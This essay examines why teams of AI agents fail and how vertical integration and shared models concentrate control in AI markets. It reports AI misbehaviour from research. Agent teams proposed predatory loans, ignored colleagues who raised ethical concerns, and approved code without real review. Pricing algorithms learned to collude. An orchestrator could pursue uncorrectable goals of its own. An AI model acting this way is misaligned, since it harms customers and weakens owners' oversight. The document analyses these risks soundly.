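Agents with different evidence can gain a lot from sharing it. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and have to work out whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the tosses leaves the odds at 50:50, but knowing all three gives the answer. This fits the view in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) that teams are easiest to justify when their members have different permissions, models, owners or expertise.

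### Why teams of agents fail

One cause of failure is lost context. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent should be able to solve alone, such as finding a path through a grid. They then divided the information between two copies of the same model and let them talk. The weakest models lost about half of the success they had when working alone, and even the strongest lost some. Copies invented facts that neither had seen, forgot to ask for what the other knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions that warned against these mistakes recovered about 38% of the loss.

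Better models could probably remove much of this loss, since it shrank steadily as models became more capable. But somebody still has to pass on the missing half, which takes time. Dividing the work can also prevent lost context, because no agent has to keep track of everything. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, failures to use earlier information made up 16–25% of errors at baseline and 8% in teams with an orchestrator.

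Agents can also pass on errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2 times in teams without communication and 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator. These figures, estimated from records of each run, measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi explains how discussion can make good agents worse. Suppose in each round, an agent with the wrong answer has a 30% chance of correcting it, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of abandoning it. If half of the agents start out right, 60% are right after one round. If 90% start out right, only 84% are. Discussion helps only if fewer than 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% start out right. This calculation assumes these chances don't depend on how many other agents are right, which is unrealistic, but it gives one reason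 why teams may help less as models improve.

The order of checking matters too. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which each agent in a chain may fix an error or introduce one. The agent with the highest ratio of fixes to new errors should go last. Suppose one checker fixes 60% of errors but spoils 10% of correct work, and another fixes 40% but spoils only 2%. If half of the work is wrong at first, 16.5% is wrong at the end when the checker that spoils less goes last, and 19.3% when it goes first. Better models would pass on fewer errors, but every handover would still be another chance to introduce one.

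A third cause is that an agent's objective can conflict with the purpose of the whole. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave single agents and teams 12 tasks that set business success against ethics. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client in a situation based on a real case brought by a US agency. The other two involved building software to recommend news or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals than single agents but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, ethics meant keeping to principles from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models. (Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.)

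Shen and colleagues describe one case in which a bank wanted to make more money from loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it judged this predatory, and suggested financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team of agents proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

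Nobody had told these agents to be unethical. The managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the wider effects. Some agents raised concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, reviewers often approved work after running the existing tests, without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

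Single agents' refusals explain only part of the ethics gap, since 78% of it remained in the consultancy tasks after the researchers removed refusals. People who rated a sample of the proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 for news recommendations. Two GPT models showed little gap overall, though one scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

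Better models can therefore remove much of this problem, but not reliably. The orchestrator could also copy its ethical limits into every order if it knew them in advance, but in the software tasks, agents usually discovered the conflict only after starting work. The number of agents made little difference among consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, so this kind of failure may not get worse with every agent added.

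The last cause is shared blind spots, which come from copying agents rather than dividing the work. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of identical models playing a simple game. In each round, two agents each chose one of two words and scored points if they chose the same one. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word for each possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups.

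GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. Groups also sometimes reversed their members' preferences. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues call this "misalignment", meaning a departure from the agents' own initial preferences, not from human values.

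A trial with ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a thousand will behave. However, the agents in the game had no agent in charge. An orchestrator could prevent the drift by telling its subagents which word or calendar format to use, but if it chose badly, every subagent would repeat its mistake. Better models may have fewer weaknesses, but copies of the same model will still share any that remain.

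### What would limit perfectly loyal copies?

Even if an orchestrator could fill its organisation with identical copies that share its goals, report honestly and never lobby, their knowledge would diverge as they worked. A copy that spends a day working on the calendar, for example, learns things that the others don't. In the 1950s the economist Jacob Marschak studied teams like this, whose members want the same thing but know different things.

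Combining what the agents know takes time. Suppose the orchestrator has to combine 1,000 reports that each take a minute to read. By itself, it would need 1,000 minutes. If 100 copies of it each read ten reports, ten more copies each read ten of the resulting summaries, and the orchestrator reads the final ten, the job takes 30 minutes (ignoring the time to write the summaries). Ten times as many reports would need another level of copies and add ten minutes. The delay grows slowly with the number of reports, but each level is another chance to leave out something important.

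If the clinics' needs change every 20 minutes, a plan based on all the reports will always be out of date. So the orchestrator has to let lower-level copies decide with only part of the information, and two copies may make incompatible choices even if both are loyal. Faster models would shorten the delay, but conditions may also change faster if customers and competitors use AI.

Better communication would also help. Kim and colleagues point out that agents currently have to turn their reasoning into text, which sets a minimum time and cost for every message. Patel expects future agents to share their internal representations directly, without misunderstanding each other. But the receiving agent would still have to process each message. Patel himself also suggests that compressing ideas into words may force agents to work out what matters.

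Jobs that need several agents to act at the same time are especially sensitive to delay. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of identical models in a game-like world earned only about 6% of the possible reward at each difficulty level (easy, medium and hard). Larger open-weight models didn't always do better than smaller ones. Some of this failure probably reflects poor spatial reasoning, which is also a problem for single agents, so the scores don't measure coordination alone.

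Loyal copies also tend to be wrong about the same things. Suppose an app has 1,000 bugs and each tester misses 100 of them. If three testers' misses are unrelated, only about one bug gets past all three. But if the testers are copies, 80 of those 100 may be bugs that no copy can recognise. Then about 80 bugs get past all of them, whether there are three copies or a thousand.

Averaging has the same problem. If each estimate has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* estimates has a typical error of

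σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Suppose copies of an agent each estimate how long a job will take, with a typical error of 8 hours and a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. Averaging the estimates of sixteen unrelated estimators would reduce the error to 2 hours. Averaging those of sixteen copies reduces it only to about 4.4 hours, and no number of copies can get it below 4.

An agent with a different model can be more useful than another thousand copies, even if it is worse overall. Suppose the outside tester misses 150 bugs in 1,000, but its misses are independent of those of the orchestrator's copies. It should then miss only about 12 of the 80 bugs that no copy can find. The orchestrator therefore has a reason to keep buying some tests, or at least to run some subagents on another developer's model.

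This works for bugs because the orchestrator can check whether a reported bug is real. It is harder when the orchestrator can't tell which agent is right. In a small web-search trial by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

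## Does vertical integration concentrate control?

The company behind an orchestrator could buy the firm that runs the security tester instead of hiring the tester. It could also merge with the developer of the orchestrator's underlying model. Either would be vertical integration, which brings successive stages of production under one owner.

A vertical merger nearly always concentrates control, because decision rights that belonged to two owners now belong to one. It doesn't necessarily increase market power, which is the ability to charge well above cost or keep competitors out. Competition law deals mostly with market power, so a merger that customers welcome and regulators allow can still leave fewer people in charge.

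### When a merger lowers prices

Suppose one developer has the only model good enough for security testing, and one firm is the only seller of tests that use it. At a price of *P* dollars, customers buy *Q* thousand tests a day, where

*P* = 10 − *Q*.

Each test costs the developer $2 in computing, and the testing firm's only cost is what it pays the developer. If the developer charges *w* dollars a test, the firm earns most by selling *Q* = (10 − *w*)/2. The developer therefore chooses *w* to maximise

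(*w* − 2)(10 − *w*)/2,

which gives *w* = 6. The firm sells 2,000 tests a day at $8 each. The developer earns $8,000 a day and the firm earns $4,000, so together they earn $12,000.

If the two merge, they maximise (8 − *Q*)*Q*. They sell 4,000 tests a day at $6 each and make a profit of $16,000. Economists call the original problem double marginalisation, because each monopolist adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. Customers gain too, as the difference between what the tests are worth to them and what they pay rises from $2,000 a day to $8,000. But one owner now decides both how the model develops and how the tests work.

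The same gain is possible without a merger. The developer could charge $2 a test plus a fixed fee of $10,000 a day. The firm would then choose a price of $6, earn $16,000 before the fee and keep $6,000. Both companies would be better off than at the start and would still have separate owners. The fee is risky for the firm if demand is uncertain, which is one reason it might prefer to sell itself. Lower prices are therefore a good argument for a merger only when a contract like this won't work.

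### When a merger shuts out rivals

In the 1950s and 1960s many economists feared that a monopolist could buy a firm in the next market and monopolise that market too. As Riordan (2005) recounts in *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration*, the Chicago School of economists and lawyers replied that a monopolist can earn its monopoly profit only once. If dozens of identical testing firms compete, they sell tests at cost. The developer can charge them $6 a test, they resell at $6, and the developer earns the full $16,000 without owning any of them. Buying one would not increase its profit, so a developer that does so presumably has another reason, such as efficiency.

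Riordan describes a study of American railways by Grimm, Winston and Evans that tested the Chicago argument. It covered routes where one railway had the only line from A to B but faced competition from B to C. If the argument were right, competition on the second leg wouldn't help customers sending goods from A to C, because the monopolist could take the whole profit on the first leg. But customers did significantly better where more railways competed on the second leg. Limits on what railways could charge may explain this result, so it doesn't conclusively refute the argument.

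Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, found a gap in the Chicago argument. Suppose the developer negotiates privately with each of two testing firms. It offers each firm 2,000 tests a day for $12,000, which the firm could just recover by selling the tests at $6 each. Once the first firm has signed, the developer earns more by selling the second firm 3,000 tests. The price falls to $5, so the second firm can pay $15,000, and the developer makes $9,000 instead of $8,000 on that deal after computing costs. But the first firm takes in only $10,000 for tests that cost it $12,000.

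The first firm expects this, so it won't pay $12,000. In equilibrium each firm buys about 2,670 tests, the price is about $4.67, and the developer earns about $14,200. The developer is a monopolist, but it can't get the full monopoly profit because neither firm believes it will limit its sales to the other.

If the developer buys the first firm, any test it sells to the second firm reduces its own division's profits. It therefore stops supplying the second firm, which economists call foreclosure, and sells 4,000 tests itself at $6 each. The merged company charges $6 in both examples, but here customers lose because they were paying $4.67 before the merger.

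Hart and Tirole argue that a supplier's promise to deal only with the first firm is no easy substitute for a merger, because the first firm can't easily check what the supplier ships to others unless it has residual control over the supplier's buildings, trucks and stock. Outsiders could also resell the product, and courts dislike exclusive contracts that shut out competitors. A merger avoids the problem because the two parts share their profits and the owner can stop either part from diverting money.

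The second firm may not lose its supply completely. If another developer has a slightly more expensive model, the merged company will keep selling to the second firm, but only as much as that developer would have sold, at a price slightly below that developer's.

Hart and Tirole also consider shortages, which seem the most relevant case for AI. Suppose two suppliers of computing power can't meet demand from two companies that build agents. If one supplier merges with one agent company, it sends its scarce capacity to its new partner. The other agent company suffers and may close. That would leave the second supplier with only one customer, and it might stop investing. To prevent this, the second supplier may buy the struggling company. The market would then consist of two integrated groups, even if neither merger made anything more efficient.

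Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. A merged supplier can stop competing for its rival's orders, which lets the remaining supplier charge the rival more. But Choi and Yi (1996) note in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure with Investment* that this result fails if the merged supplier can't commit to its price, because it would be tempted to undercut the remaining supplier and take the order. A developer might overcome this temptation by designing its model to work well only with its own agents.

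The Chicago argument is correct under its assumptions, but they are demanding. Hart and Tirole don't conclude that vertical mergers are usually harmful, since a merger may also remove hold-up or avoid duplicated investment. They recommend the most suspicion when the merging companies are large or efficient compared with their rivals, and when those companies did a lot of business with outsiders before merging.

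### What owners want from their suppliers

These theories assume that a company buys a supplier to control where its products go. In *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2012) checked whether the products move inside the company. They used US surveys from 1993 and 1997, which covered about 6.3 million shipments. Their sample had about 67,500 yearly records of plants whose owner also had a plant in an industry that buys such products. They counted a shipment as internal if it went to a postcode where the owner had a plant in such an industry.

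Almost half of the plants sent nothing to their owner's other plants. The median plant sent 0.4% of its shipments inside the firm, and less than 0.1% by value. About 1% of plants shipped only inside the firm. These plants were large, which helps explain why internal shipments still made up 16% of the total.

A low share could be misleading if the supplying plant is much bigger than the plant it serves. For example, a copper mill that makes $100 million of metal might meet all the needs of its owner's pipe factory with $10 million of it. To allow for this, Atalay and colleagues also compared internal shipments with what the firm's own factories could use, and the median was still only 0.3%.

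*Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2014) argues that owners mainly want to share intangible inputs, such as good management and knowledge of a market. After a firm bought a plant, the plant began to ship to places where the firm already had customers and to make products the firm already made. This evidence is indirect because nobody recorded the knowledge moving. Ownership also affects the movement of goods. *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2019) found that when a firm owned one more plant in a postcode that could use its goods, shipments there increased as much as they would with a 40% cut in distance.

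If AI companies are similar, an orchestrator's owner might buy the testing firm and never send it a job. The owner might want to share its own data, tools and customers with the tester's agent. This motive could be stronger for agents than for factories, because a company can copy instructions and model weights in minutes, while factories need years to absorb a new owner's methods. A regulator who looked only at trade between the two companies would see little reason for the merger, even though all the residual control over the tester had changed hands.

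### When headquarters can know what its branches know

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never have all the knowledge they need, because much of it is local and hard to pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether this argument still holds if AI can collect such knowledge, using their example of a café chain in which each manager works to learn local tastes.

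As in the calendar-service example, the parties divide the proceeds by Shapley bargaining, which averages what each party adds over all the orders in which they could join. The two managers can't work together without headquarters, so in the half of the orders where a manager joins before headquarters, her effort counts only for what she could do alone. In one sixth of the orders, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she joins last and completes the chain.

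Let *v* be the value of an extra unit of her effort when she and headquarters run just her café. Two numbers then determine who should own the cafés:

- α is the share of *v* that she could produce alone if she owned her café. It runs from 0 to 1.
- λ is the number by which *v* is multiplied when headquarters controls both cafés and can coordinate them. It is at least 1.

If she owns her café, her reward for an extra unit of effort includes *v*/6 + α*v*/2. If headquarters owns both, these terms are replaced by λ*v*/6. (The reward for completing the chain is the same either way.) Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to invest if

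λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. So if the condition holds, all three parties invest more under central ownership, and it is the better arrangement. For example, if *v* is $12, α is 0.2 and λ is 2, these terms are worth $4 to the manager under central ownership and $3.20 if she owns her café.

None of this holds if the manager can't pass on her knowledge. If headquarters owns both cafés but deals with only one manager, the other café is useless because nobody there knows the neighbourhood. Owning both cafés therefore gives headquarters no coordination gain to bargain with, and its incentive to invest is the same whoever owns them. But the manager loses what she could have earned alone if headquarters owns her café. Local ownership is then better however large λ is, in line with Hart and Moore's result on indispensable people.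 Once AI turns her knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Central ownership may still be better if the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose α is 0.5 and λ is 2, which is below the threshold of 2.5. The managers then invest less under central ownership, which might cost $16 in total. If headquarters' extra investment adds $50, the chain still gains from centralising.

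Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then limit how much headquarters can handle. With *N* cafés, of which it can process information about only *K*, central ownership is better if

λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With eleven cafés and α = 0.5, the second bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 12/10 = 1.6. If headquarters can process four cafés, λ must exceed 11/4 × 1.6 = 4.4. If AI lets it process all eleven, λ only has to exceed 1.6. If coordination triples the value of effort (λ = 3), the chain meets the condition once headquarters can process six cafés. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, central ownership could still be the better arrangement when headquarters can process only four.

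The model oversimplifies coordination. It keeps λ the same whether headquarters coordinates two cafés or eleven, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption. The experiments with teams of agents in the previous section suggest that each extra member can bring new errors. Nobody has measured λ or α for a real company, so the model can predict the direction in which AI shifts ownership but not the size of the shift.

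They also list reasons why some decisions would stay local:

- Data may be scarce for rare situations, such as unusual illnesses.
- A distant controller may be too slow. A rover on Mars can't wait several minutes for instructions.
- People may want a human judge or doctor even when a machine would decide as well.

They expect such cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves.

### Evidence from shops

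Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best evidence comes from retailing, where Mrs. Fields Cookies was an early example. From 1987, Walmart linked its stores by satellite to its head office in Arkansas, where managers could see what each store sold. By 1991 it had a system that wrote each store's orders automatically. Central managers, not store managers, chose what each store stocked and how much.

Retail also became more concentrated. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that spend heavily on information technology have tended to grow.

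The Walmart case is direct evidence that better information can centralise decisions. The market shares are much weaker evidence because they measure sales rather than who decides, and they mostly predate the AI systems in question. Most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains spreading into new places. When a chain opens a shop in a town, shoppers may have more choice, which can reduce market power there. But a distant head office makes the decisions about that shop, so control of the town's shops can still become more concentrated.

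### Could AI move control the other way?

Goldfarb discusses the model in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* and points out that headquarters has hard-to-transfer knowledge too. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while much of the local manager's job is already written down in a manual. If AI makes the head office's knowledge available to everyone, a café owner could forecast demand and plan her stock without joining a franchise.

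Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. Online marketplaces such as Amazon's already handle payments and delivery for millions of small sellers, who still make their own business decisions. Generative AI has also spread quickly, and by late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 used it. Goldfarb sees no specific reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper to expect later systems to spread more slowly, though he says the pace will depend on competition and regulation.

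The dispute is partly about what counts as centralisation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted billion-dollar companies with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as a sign of centralisation because one person would decide everything in a large business. Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation, since one person could compete with a corporation.

Goldfarb is right that the model doesn't determine which way knowledge flows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this but reply that where coordination matters a lot, central ownership keeps its advantage even if knowledge flows both ways. Goldfarb's examples also have a weakness, because the business owners in them still depend on another company. A seller on Amazon sets her own prices, but Amazon decides where she appears in the search results. A café owner who leaves a franchise and relies on an AI model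 is independent of the franchise, but the developer can change the model's price or behaviour. Goldfarb recognises this danger and thinks competing models and open models would limit it.

### A sudden shift to a few broad firms

Cheaper coordination could also change how many industries a firm works in. Hadfield and Koh distinguish economies of scale, which come from doing more of the same thing, from economies of scope, which come from doing different things together. AI could increase both. Shared training data favours economies of scale. Economies of scope could arise if an agent trained to check dental records also turned out to be good at checking insurance claims, since its owner could then enter that market cheaply.

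The change may be abrupt. In *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) model firms that compete using scarce capabilities. Firms can merge, split up or acquire new capabilities, and an industry is stable when no such move would be profitable. The researchers found upper and lower limits on the size of the largest firm, and both rise abruptly as more markets come to value the same capabilities.

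Random networks show how a small change can have a large effect. Suppose a network contains thousands of markets, and randomly chosen pairs are linked to represent a need for the same skill. If each market has 0.9 links on average, every connected group is tiny. At 1.5 links, one group contains about 58% of the markets. A firm that can move along the links can reach a large share of the markets only in the second case.

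This possibility is a good reason not to assume industries will keep changing as slowly as they have so far, but the model doesn't predict whether or when AI would reach the threshold. It also contradicts the headless-firm prediction of many small specialists, unless those specialists have skills that don't carry over to other markets. Hadfield and Koh add that a firm can be large without having market power. A company active in fifty industries might face strong competitors in each and still make decisions across all of them.

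### One model behind many orchestrators

Control can concentrate without any merger. Suppose 100 companies each run an orchestrator and each have 1% of the market for booking apps. Competition authorities often measure concentration by summing the squares of companies' percentage shares, which here gives 100 × 1² = 100, a very low figure. But if 60 of the orchestrators run on one developer's model, an update to that model could change overnight how apps with 60% of the market handle patient records, without any of the 60 companies deciding on it.

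The developer gets part of its power from training the model, because training largely determines what the model does where the orchestrators' instructions leave gaps. The developer can also raise its price, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model. By the incorporation test, it hasn't absorbed the orchestrators, because their owners can still write the instructions and switch to another supplier. The orchestrators still depend on the developer, and their dependence grows with the cost of switching.

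Companies that use the same model also share its mistakes. Hadfield and Koh compare this danger with the "flash crash" of 2010, when financial markets lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made that crash worse.

They also raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion". In experiments, independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to, and there is real-world evidence of this from German petrol stations. A developer that sells agents to competing companies would profit if its agents were good at keeping prices high, because every buyer would pay more for them. The buyers wouldn't need to meet or even know about each other.

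### How integrated is the AI industry?

Google is the most integrated of the leading developers. It designs its own AI chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and puts them into products such as its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic have depended more on contracts, often with companies that are also their shareholders.

After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26%. The foundation appoints the board, so Microsoft has less formal control despite its larger stake. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Google also competes with it. In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to buying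 $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

These deals are more like the long coal contracts than GM's purchase of Fisher Body. They let a supplier build expensive data centres for one customer without owning that customer. It is also harder for any one supplier to hold up a developer that has several. But when computing power is scarce, a supplier with its own models has the motive Hart and Tirole describe for serving itself first.

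Figures on market shares come largely from investors, and they disagree about who is ahead. Menlo Ventures and the venture capital firm a16z each put a company they have invested in first. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic at 32% of companies' use of language models in mid-2025, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Its December report gave the three companies 40%, 27% and 21%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, published by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, estimated that OpenAI took about 56% of large companies' spending on models in late 2025.

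In each survey, a few developers have most of the market. Menlo's mid-2025 shares give a concentration index of about 2,130, and OpenAI's 56% share alone would put the index above 3,100. Under 2023 American guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The market for products built on the models is much less concentrated. Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least ten AI products with yearly revenue above $1 billion and 50 above $100 million, and found that applications took more than half of companies' AI spending. But most of those products probably run on models from a handful of developers.

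This is less alarming because the leaders change and customers often buy from several developers. On Menlo's figures, OpenAI's share of use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% about 18 months later. In a panel of about 1,000 companies cited by a16z, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so about 40% or more used both. A company that already uses two models can move work between them fairly easily. However, these surveys are about a year old, and none measures how hard it would be to move an agent with months of accumulated memory.

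### Who gains control?

The shareholders of a merged company gain the formal right to appoint the people who run it, but they may not gain much real authority because they can't follow most of what an orchestrator does. A merger can even reduce the authority of human owners as a group.

In the earlier example of real authority, the company could judge 20% of the technical choices and its orchestrator 80%, so the orchestrator decided 64%. Suppose one buyer takes over ten such companies but has only as much time as one of the old owners, so it can judge only 2% of the choices. The orchestrators then decide (1 − 0.02) × 0.8, or about 78%. Formal control is ten times as concentrated, and most of the real authority the old owners lost went to the orchestrators.

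The buyer could hire managers to check the choices, which would give the managers real authority. It could also use another AI agent as a checker, but if the orchestrators and the checker all run on one developer's model, that developer's training affects both the decisions and the review.

An AI would gain control in its own right only if it used this authority for goals that neither its owner nor its developer had chosen, and they couldn't correct it. Mergers wouldn't cause this fault, but they would make it more dangerous, because one faulty orchestrator could then affect ten companies. Ten separate owners would also have more chances to notice a problem, unless they all relied on the same checker.

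Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry about political power as well, because larger firms can afford more lobbying and firms whose AI systems summarise the news can affect what people know. They also suggest that people may invest less in education if AI lowers the return on it, which could weaken democracy in the long run. These effects are plausible but much more speculative than the ownership model, and they depend on how far governments hold such firms to account.

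### What the law can reach

Competition law treats coordination differently inside and outside a firm. Two competing companies that agree on a price break the law in most countries. But in a 1984 case about the pipe maker Copperweld, the US Supreme Court decided that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other. An orchestrator may therefore set prices for all its subagents, while two rival companies could be taken to court if their agents agreed on the same prices. This difference gives companies that want to coordinate an extra reason to merge.

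Courts look beyond legal form. In 2010 the US Supreme Court decided that the 32 teams of the National Football League were separate decision-makers when they licensed their logos, even though they did so through a jointly owned company. Sharing a supplier can also raise antitrust concerns. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, partly because the software used the landlords' private data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the use of that data.

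Merger law lets regulators block a purchase or attach conditions. When the door maker Premdor bought its supplier Masonite in 2001, the Justice Department made Masonite sell a plant to a new competitor. But regulators mainly ask whether a merger will harm competition. They would have little reason to stop the merger in the first example, no matter how many decisions it moved to one owner, because it cuts the price of a test from $8 to $6.

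Merger law also doesn't normally cover growth from within. As Riordan explains, a company that builds its own new capacity usually expands the market, so this growth is presumably less worrying. An orchestrator that starts 10,000 subagents hasn't acquired another company. It could therefore put every independent tester out of business without a merger to review, although rules against abusing a dominant position might apply.

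Control without ownership is a harder case. The EU's merger rules cover any contract or other arrangement that gives one company "decisive influence" over another, which is close to the incorporation test. In March 2025 the UK's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation. It thought Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. Whether one depends on the other for computing power seems a sensible question to ask about an orchestrator and its testers too, but the answer can change whenever someone signs a new computing contract.

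Portability rules, which let customers take their data elsewhere, reduce the dependence itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention them as a way to help new competitors. The EU's Data Act, for instance, gives customers a right to switch cloud providers and is due to end switching charges in January 2027. In the café model, a manager who can take her records and use them with another system could produce more alone, so α rises. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for λ rises from 1.6 to 2.8. Central ownership might still be better, but only headquarters' own investment could justify it.

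Portability can also backfire, because making the manager's knowledge portable means turning it into data, which headquarters can then own. The rule protects her only if she gets a usable copy and headquarters can't keep one. The security tester's firm would need the same protection for its agent's notes, and it would also need somewhere to take them. If every other orchestrator runs on the same developer's model, the firm would still depend on that developer after leaving a customer.
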